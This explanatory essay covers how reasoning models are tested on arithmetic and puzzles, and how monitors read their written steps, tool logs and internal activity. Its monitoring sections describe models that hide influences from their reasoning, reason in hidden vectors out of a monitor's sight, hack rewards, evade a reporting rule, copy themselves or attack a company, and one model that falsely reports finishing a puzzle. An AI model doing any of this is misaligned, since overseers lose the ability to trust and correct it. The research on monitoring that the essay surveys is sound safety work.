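The procedure is the same, but the table now has 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 entries, and many differ from those in base 10. A model that answers 10003 probably added in base 10. A model that answers 11114 may have added in base 9, or converted both numbers to base 10, added them, and converted the sum back, so the written steps need checking.

The change of base also removes the carry chain. In base 9, a column passes on an incoming carry only if its digits add up to 8, and none of these columns do. Replacing 5216 with 4106 restores the chain, because each of the three left-hand columns then adds up to 8, and the answer is 10004. A tester who reused the old sums in base 9 would change the amount of lookahead along with the rules.

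The model should attempt the whole set under all four conditions. If it does poorly in base 9 until the prompt explains when to carry, it could execute the rule but didn't apply it unprompted. If it still does poorly with that explanation and the errors start after column 20, it is more likely losing its place. With Python, the score should be close to 100% at every length, which mostly shows that the model knows how to use Python for base conversion.

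### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

A widely reported argument in 2025 was largely about which of these conditions a test should use. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules:

- **Tower of Hanoi.** The model moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time and never onto a smaller disk. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
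- **Checker Jumping.** Red and blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over each other. With *n* of each colour, this takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing.** Pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World.** The model rearranges stacks of blocks, moving only the top block of a stack each time.

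The models wrote out every move, and a simulator checked each one. One illegal move made the whole solution wrong. The researchers collected 25 attempts per size. They banned tools, so the test measured what the models could do with written steps alone.

Accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. On Tower of Hanoi, the models began to fail at seven or eight disks. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 to 50 of 255. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models also wrote less reasoning, although most had plenty of room to write more.

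Shojaee and colleagues then supplied the steps by putting the algorithm in the prompt, and the models failed at about the same problem sizes. The researchers conclude that the models have trouble executing logical steps as well as finding a solution.

This conclusion is reasonable for Tower of Hanoi, though the supplied algorithm wasn't easy to follow. It was recursive, so it solves a puzzle of *n* disks by first solving one of *n* − 1, and the model has to remember where it is in every unfinished smaller puzzle. A simpler method alternates between moving the smallest disk, always in the same direction around the pegs, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. For Checker Jumping, the prompt gave a general search that tries moves and backs out of dead ends. A model following it still has to do the searching, so the lack of improvement on that puzzle is weaker evidence about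 execution.

#### Sudden failure and steady errors

Accuracy can collapse suddenly as puzzles grow even if the model's error rate per move stays constant. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and so roughly squares the success rate. A model that solves 90% of puzzles at one size would solve 81% at the next, then 66%, 43%, 19% and 3%. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, criticise the study for not comparing its results with such a baseline.

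But some of the results don't fit a constant error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves on puzzles with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. With a constant error rate, the first mistake should come at about the same point in both. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at eight disks when it ran without the usual randomness in choosing tokens. With randomness it solved 18.2% at that size, so randomly choosing bad tokens wasn't the main cause.

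*BeyondBench* (2025) describes a failure that looks like more than an isolated error. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, made 22 correct moves on a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle and then tried to move disk 5 onto the smaller disk 3. It continued with illegal moves until move 63, then stated in its output that all the disks had reached their destination. Seven disks need at least 127 moves, while 63 is the minimum for six. The model had failed to track both the positions of the disks and the number of moves remaining.

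#### Output limits and impossible puzzles

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) argues that the Tower of Hanoi test counted limits on output length as failures of reasoning. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the full solution with twelve disks but not thirteen. Some models also stopped early and wrote that they were doing so to keep the answer from getting too long.

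This explains failures on the largest puzzles but not on those with eight or nine disks. Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed well before the limit and suggests that they misjudged how much space they had. But a model could stop early to save space without first making an illegal move, and Shojaee and colleagues point out that the illegal moves came early in the solutions. Their revised paper drops puzzles with more than twelve disks.

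The criticism of River Crossing is stronger. With three seats in the boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the original study marked models wrong for not solving those cases. The revised version stops at five pairs and argues that its conclusion stands because most models failed at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Lawsen also notes that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than any valid one, although the grading accepted both.

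Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To remove the output limit, they asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position reached so far. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. This is good evidence against output length as the main cause, although the model still had to get all 255 moves of the eight-disk puzzle right, so small errors could add up as before. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They struggled from four disks onwards, usually making legal moves back and forth without making progress.

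Using only solvable versions of River Crossing changed the result. With a four-seat boat, Gemini reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs, which took up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four and five pairs and a three-seat boat. The large puzzles are easier because they can be solved by repeating a simple pattern in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. For 100 pairs, this takes 197 crossings. A long solution is therefore not necessarily hard, and a 2025 model could write out a long one correctly when it had little to keep track of.

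#### The same puzzles with tools

Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. They wrote it with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. He takes the programs as proof that the models' reasoning was intact. But the puzzle is a standard programming exercise. As with the addition program, writing the code mainly shows that the models could describe the procedure, whereas the original test required them to execute it.

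*Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (Song, Yue and Zhang, 2025) compared the two directly, using DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 with and without its thinking mode. Each model had five attempts at each size of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. When Python ran the models' programs, all four solved the puzzle every time at all sizes tested, up to 13 disks. When the models had to work through their own code in writing, none solved it with nine disks or more. Nine disks need only 511 moves, or roughly 5,000 tokens, so the answer would have fitted. A separate notepad that let the models continue over several rounds didn't help with nine disks.

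In these results, success with Python doesn't depend on the number of disks, as one would expect from a general procedure, but success with written execution does. In writing, the DeepSeek models had some success with seven disks but none with nine, while Qwen 3 already failed every time with five disks, or with seven in its thinking mode. Python gave all four a perfect score on Tower of Hanoi, but on Blocks World DeepSeek-R1 solved every puzzle with it and DeepSeek-V3 only one in five. Song and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning models beat ordinary ones once both have tools therefore fits the Blocks World results but not the Tower of Hanoi ones.

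Two of their other results look wrong. They report that DeepSeek-R1 with Python solved River Crossing in four out of five attempts at every size up to 13 pairs, but the larger puzzles have no solution with the original boat sizes, which they say they kept. They also report that no model ever solved Checker Jumping, even with Python and three checkers of each colour. A short search program can solve that puzzle almost instantly, so the required answer format may have caused at least some of these failures.

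Khan and colleagues give an example in which the tool score does reveal something about the model. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini both used Python to solve River Crossing with up to five pairs, usually by searching through the possibilities. With 20 pairs, that search became too large. GPT-4o wrote a plausible plan and ran it without noticing that it broke the rules. Although o4-mini also began with a faulty plan, it tested the plan in Python, found the error and switched to moving people in pairs. This is only one case, but checking and replacing a plan is a real ability that a test without tools could have missed.

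Shojaee and colleagues defend their ban on tools by comparing it to a maths exam where students have to integrate by hand, because the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether they understand the method. This is a good reason to ban tools when testing execution. It doesn't support the broader claim that the models' thinking is an illusion, because the models could often state a correct method that they couldn't carry out for hundreds of moves. Many people could likewise explain Tower of Hanoi and still make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves.

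These experiments tested models from 2025 or earlier, and current models may fail only on much larger problems. The disagreement about what to measure doesn't depend on the problem size at which models fail.

### Reporting scores with and without tools

Developers now often publish two scores for the same test, one without tools and one with a code interpreter or web search. This is better than a single score, but models tested "without tools" can usually still reason at length before answering. A score obtained this way belongs in the "written steps" row of the table above, because it doesn't measure what the network can do in a few forward passes. Two developers may also allow very different amounts of reasoning under the same label.

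The gap between the two scores can also mislead. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) examined six tool-calling models on five benchmarks of questions about images. In many attempts, the models requested a new view of the image but didn't use it, or used it but planned their calls badly. A minority of well-judged attempts accounted for most of the average gain. A model that scores ten points higher with tools may therefore not have used their output in most of its answers.

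For arithmetic, a developer could check this by having the calculator return a wrong total in some test runs. If the calculator returns 10013 for 4787 + 5216 and the model still answers 10003, the model either did the sum itself or noticed the mistake. With two 50-digit numbers, a model that can't reliably add them would have to repeat the wrong total.

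## What a monitor can learn from written steps and tool logs

A developer can test whether a model uses a calculator's result by making the calculator return a wrong total, but most people who rely on the model have only the question, the answer and perhaps the text in between. A *monitor* is a person or program that reads this text to catch mistakes or misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes automated monitors that flag suspicious reasoning so that other software can block the response, replace it with a safer action or send it for review.

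### Why reading the steps might work

Korbak and colleagues, about 40 researchers from AI companies, universities and research institutes, argue for this kind of monitoring roughly as follows:

1. Some tasks need more steps in a row than a forward pass has room for.
2. A model doing such a task has to store intermediate results and build on them. In a transformer, information can get from a late layer back to an early one only through the text that the model writes.
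3. People can read this text, because the model learned to write from human writing.
4. A reader can therefore follow, and check, at least some of the reasoning behind the answer.

The theorems on nested expressions and shuffled cups support the first premise, if the usual conjecture about circuits holds. The second premise follows from the transformer's design, but it covers only part of the reasoning, because the model has to write down only what it needs to remember and the rest can stay inside the network.

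The third premise describes current models, and further training could make it false. Korbak and colleagues point out that rewarding a model only for correct answers does nothing to keep its steps readable. Rewarding steps that look good could make them a less accurate record of how the model reached its decision.

For now, the written steps seem readable. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate the written reasoning of five reasoning models on difficult problems the models had solved. It scored *legibility*, whether a person can follow the text, and *coverage*, whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the answer. The models averaged 97% to almost 100% for legibility and 95% to 99% for coverage. To check the rater, the researchers replaced words in some solutions with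 nonsense or deleted an important step, and its scores fell.

These scores measure the text and can't show that the model used it. Claude's account of carrying the 1 in 36 + 59 would probably have scored well on both, even though Claude added the numbers a different way.

### Checking a sum line by line

Arithmetic is well suited to monitoring because the procedure determines every line. A short program can check that each line uses the right digits from the question, that the total is correct, that the carry matches the total and reaches the next line, and that the answer consists of the digits written. These checks require no judgement, whereas a monitor can recompute few of the steps in a legal argument.

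Suppose a model adds 4787 and 5216 like this:

```
7 + 6 + 0 = 13, write 3, carry 1
8 + 1 + 1 = 10, write 0, carry 0
7 + 2 + 0 = 9,  write 9, carry 0
4 + 5 + 0 = 9,  write 9, carry 0
no columns left
answer: 9903
```

The second line is wrong, because a total of 10 should carry 1. The lines below it are correct given that mistake, and the answer follows from them. The monitor can conclude that the answer is wrong and that one bad carry would account for it. A calculator would also have shown that the answer is wrong, but not where the working failed.

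The monitor can't yet be sure that the bad carry caused the answer. A model could also reach 9903 directly, by looking one column ahead and otherwise guessing "no carry", and write the lines to fit. The edited-carry test described earlier would help. With the carry corrected to 1, a model that calculates from its steps should answer 10003 instead of 9903.

Now suppose the lines are the same but the last one reads "answer: 10003". A test that grades only final answers would give full marks. The monitor can tell that the answer is right but doesn't follow from the steps, so the model must have reached it in some other way. It may have added the numbers directly, or noticed the mistake without writing a correction. Most current models can do a sum of this size directly, so the mismatch isn't enough to conclude that the model is hiding something or that it never uses its steps. If the same thing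 happened with two 50-digit numbers, the monitor should look for another source of the answer, such as a calculator call or a copy of the total elsewhere in the prompt.

If every written step is correct and the answer follows from them, the steps prove the answer, whether or not the model used them to reach it. A teacher can check a proof without knowing how the student found it. But to predict how the model will handle the next sum, or to find out what the model is trying to do, a monitor needs to know whether the steps produced the answer.

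### When the model doesn't need the steps

A model can compute a four-digit sum in one forward pass, so a monitor can't assume that the model needed the written steps to get the answer. Emmons and colleagues rated only difficult tasks for this reason, since on an easy task the model may write the steps to explain an answer it already has.

*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) provides weak evidence for this difference. Khanzadeh replaced the first step of GPT-4o's reasoning with a contradictory one and let the model continue. Its answer stayed essentially the same for 92% of general-knowledge questions and 96% of science questions, but for only 20% of mathematics and logic questions. The experiment covered only 30 written solutions, and another language model judged whether the answers matched. The pattern is still plausible, because a model can recall a familiar fact regardless of the written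 steps but may need them for a calculation.

Korbak and colleagues reply that the most severe harms, such as a model secretly copying itself to another computer, probably require long planning that the model would have to write out. They leave open whether this is true of all serious harms, and accept that some dangerous actions need little reasoning. Models also tend to reason in writing even when they don't have to, so a monitor can catch some misbehaviour on easier tasks. But finding none there is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

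Which tasks are easy and which are hard also changes as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that are better at predicting text also reason better without written steps, and that some architecture changes also improve this ability. The researchers expect this to make monitoring through written reasoning harder.

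A model's addition scores without written steps or tools show roughly which sums it can do unaided. If it gets almost no 50-digit sums right unaided but succeeds when it writes its steps, those correct answers probably depend on something it wrote.

### How a model got a result and why it wanted it

Suppose an AI agent handles payments for a company that must report any total above $10,000. It adds $4,787 and $5,216 and gets $10,003. The four lines of working would be the same whether the agent intends to file the report or avoid it, so a monitor can't tell which by checking the arithmetic.

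The model has to write the carry because the next column depends on it, but it can usually do the sum without writing what the total is for, so the argument from necessity doesn't help much in finding its purpose. The purpose will appear in the text if the model tends to give reasons for its steps, or if the plan is long enough that it needs to write down the goal to keep track of it. A monitor can also infer the goal from a long plan, because some combinations of steps make sense only for one purpose.

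A reasoning model's written steps often include the purpose of its actions. Korbak and colleagues cite examples from earlier research, such as "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". They think this happens because developers reward the final answer and usually don't grade the reasoning directly, so the reasoning can contain things that training discourages in the answer. They don't know how many of these statements the model needed for its task and how many came only from a tendency to write such things, which a model could lose more easily.

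### Influences that the steps leave out

A model's written steps can omit something that affected its answer. Researchers test for this by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues that tested whether models mention hints that influence their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Models that had learned to exploit hints through reinforcement learning mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Young then tested 12 open models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The models mentioned the hints at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, which depended more on a model's family and training than on its size.

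Small differences between these figures mean little. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The difference between the reasoning and the answer was much larger. By a simple keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint about 87.5% of the time in the reasoning before the answer, but only 28.6% of the time in the answer. A monitor that sees only the answer would miss most of these acknowledgements.

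Hidden influences are less of a problem in arithmetic. If the prompt includes a professor's opinion that 4787 + 5216 is 9903, a model that adopts this answer has to write at least one wrong line or give an answer that doesn't follow from its lines. A monitor can detect either without knowing about the professor. On a medical question, the model could write a persuasive argument for the wrong option that contains no step the monitor can recompute.

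Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint experiments count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A network does many things in parallel, so any short account must leave most of them out. They tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In at least 80% of the cases where a hint changed the answer, the written steps didn't mention the hint. But when they sampled 16 solutions to each question, Gemma had about a 90% chance of mentioning a hint attributed to a professor at least once. The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was in the formatting or metadata.

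Counting the best of 16 attempts overstates how often a monitor would see the hint mentioned, because a monitor normally sees only one attempt. A model with a 13% chance of mentioning the hint on each attempt would score 89%.

Zaman and Srivastava's other result is more useful for monitoring. They separated a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the written steps, and found that hints the model never mentioned still influenced the answer partly by changing those steps. A monitor can find weak points in the steps even if it doesn't know what prompted them.

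Following a hint also takes almost no working memory, so the model doesn't need to write it down. Korbak and colleagues note that these experiments don't separate what a model must write from what it tends to write. The low rates are good evidence that models don't list everything that influenced them, but much weaker evidence about whether a model can do a long calculation without writing down the intermediate results.

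### Reasoning in hidden vectors

A change in architecture could undermine the second premise. A *looped transformer* runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token, so information can return to an earlier layer without passing through the text. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* that OpenAI used this technique in part of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI researchers said they had limited its use so that the model's reasoning would stay readable. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further.

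OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) states that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Looping isn't necessarily the cause. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said he thought monitoring could become harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture.

*Latent reasoning models* replace some or all of the written steps with vectors, the lists of numbers that a network uses internally. Such a model feeds hundreds of numbers back into itself where a scratchpad would have "carry 1". Researchers can sometimes decode an intermediate result from these vectors, so a monitor might be able to read them in place of text. Three studies from 2026 tested whether models use the results that researchers can decode.

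Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, trained GPT-2 Small on word problems with Coconut and CODI, two latent reasoning methods that pass vectors from step to step. They could decode correct intermediate results from these vectors, but also from comparison models that used neither method. One comparison model had learned placeholder tokens and passed no vectors between steps, yet they decoded intermediate results from it more often than from CODI.

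The researchers then removed the hidden steps. Accuracy on the word problems fell from 35.7% to 7.7% for Coconut and from 41.8% to 25.6% for CODI, so both models had been relying on them. On a task about following links in a graph, removing the steps made almost no difference to either model. For a variant of Coconut with a different training schedule, removing the steps raised accuracy on the word problems from 30.8% to 39.1%.

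Ding, Huang and Yang (2026), *SCIT*, ran a more precise test, similar to the edited carry. In one problem, Alice has 7 red and 8 blue balls and gives away 2 red ones, which leaves 13 balls. The researchers replaced values the model had stored while solving this problem with those from another problem, where 11 red balls remained. If the model uses its hidden steps, it should now add 11 and 8 and answer 19.

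In a CODI model based on GPT-2, copying the values stored during the hidden steps made the predicted answer the model's first choice from a fixed list in more than 99% of cases. When the researchers inserted values from an unrelated problem instead, the original answer remained the first choice only 21% of the time, so this model evidently needed its hidden steps. In the models with 8 billion parameters, copying values from the hidden steps had no effect, but copying the values stored for the question did. These larger models seem to have worked from the question without using the hidden steps.

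*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) shows how a decoded value can mislead a monitor. Qwen2.5-7B had to complete sentences such as "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", without writing the country. Replacing the activity that represented the country at one position in the text changed the answer as predicted 79 percentage points more often than a random replacement did. A probe could also identify the country at least 92% of the time at the last word of the prompt, but replacing the activity there had no effect, so the model wasn't using the information at that position.

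Shalev Merin also tested two-step sums that a model answered without written steps. If the model were carrying the first result forward, replacing its activity between the first equation and the answer should have had a predictable effect, but that effect appeared in only 0.2 to 0.3% of cases. Replacing a number in the question had the expected effect in 88 to 90%. This agrees with Kudo and colleagues, who found that models work out intermediate results mainly while writing them. The evidence is less clear for Ouro-1.4B, a looped model. Changing a possible intermediate value changed the answer in 4% of cases, compared with 0.3% for a random change, and Shalev Merin leaves open whether the model uses that value.

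A monitor can read a written step such as "carry 1" without special tools, but showing that the model used the step requires editing it and checking whether the later output changes. To interpret a hidden vector, researchers first have to work out what it represents, which may differ between models and tasks.

### What a tool log adds

The software that runs a tool can keep a log of each request and result. For the miscopied museum number described earlier, the log would contain:

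```
request: calculator(4778 + 5216)
result:  9994
```

The monitor can compare the request with the question and see that the model swapped two digits. The log comes from the software that received the request, so the monitor doesn't need to doubt that the model made it. The monitor can also compare the result with the model's answer. If both give the same 50-digit total that the model couldn't have worked out directly, and the model wrote no other working, it almost certainly copied the result.

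Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues called Faithful CoT, in which a model translates a question into code and an interpreter runs the code to get the answer. This guarantees that the program is a true account of how the system calculated the answer, but it doesn't show why the model translated the question as it did. Many open-ended questions also can't be turned into code.

A log also leaves out the model's reasons. The payment agent's log would contain 4787 + 5216 = 10003 and perhaps the agent's next action. That action might suggest a purpose, but the written reasoning could state it outright. Korbak and colleagues cite research in which monitors caught misbehaviour more effectively when they read a model's reasoning as well as its actions. After OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that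 reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened.

A monitor can also check the written steps against the tool log. If a model writes that it will add the visitors for May and June but the log contains a subtraction, something went wrong, even if the monitor can't determine whether the mistake was in the plan or the request.

### Detecting errors inside the network

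A developer with access to a model's internal activity can also look for errors there. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, did this with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on sums of two three-digit numbers. They trained two probes on the activity at the equals sign, just before the answer. One predicted the first digit the model would write, and the other predicted the correct first digit. The researchers predicted an error when the two probes disagreed.

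This and similar methods detected with more than 90% accuracy whether the first digit would be right, on a set where half of the model's answers were wrong. The network therefore contained some information about the correct digit even when it wrote another one. It seems unlikely that the probes were doing the addition themselves, because they could read the digits of the question from an early layer but could read the correct answer only from much later layers.

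The same probes also detected wrong steps with over 80% accuracy in written solutions to word problems that needed only addition. When the researchers asked the model to redo the flagged steps, it corrected up to 11% of the wrong steps without spoiling any correct ones.

When errors are rare, a probe with 90% accuracy can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a model gets 1 sum in 100 wrong, and the probe correctly classifies 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. In 10,000 sums, it would catch 90 of the 100 errors but also flag 990 correct answers, so 11 of every 12 alarms would be false. For plain addition, a monitor can recompute the sum exactly with very little computation. Probes would be more valuable for mistakes that no outside program can check, but we can't infer from an experiment on addition how well they would find those mistakes.
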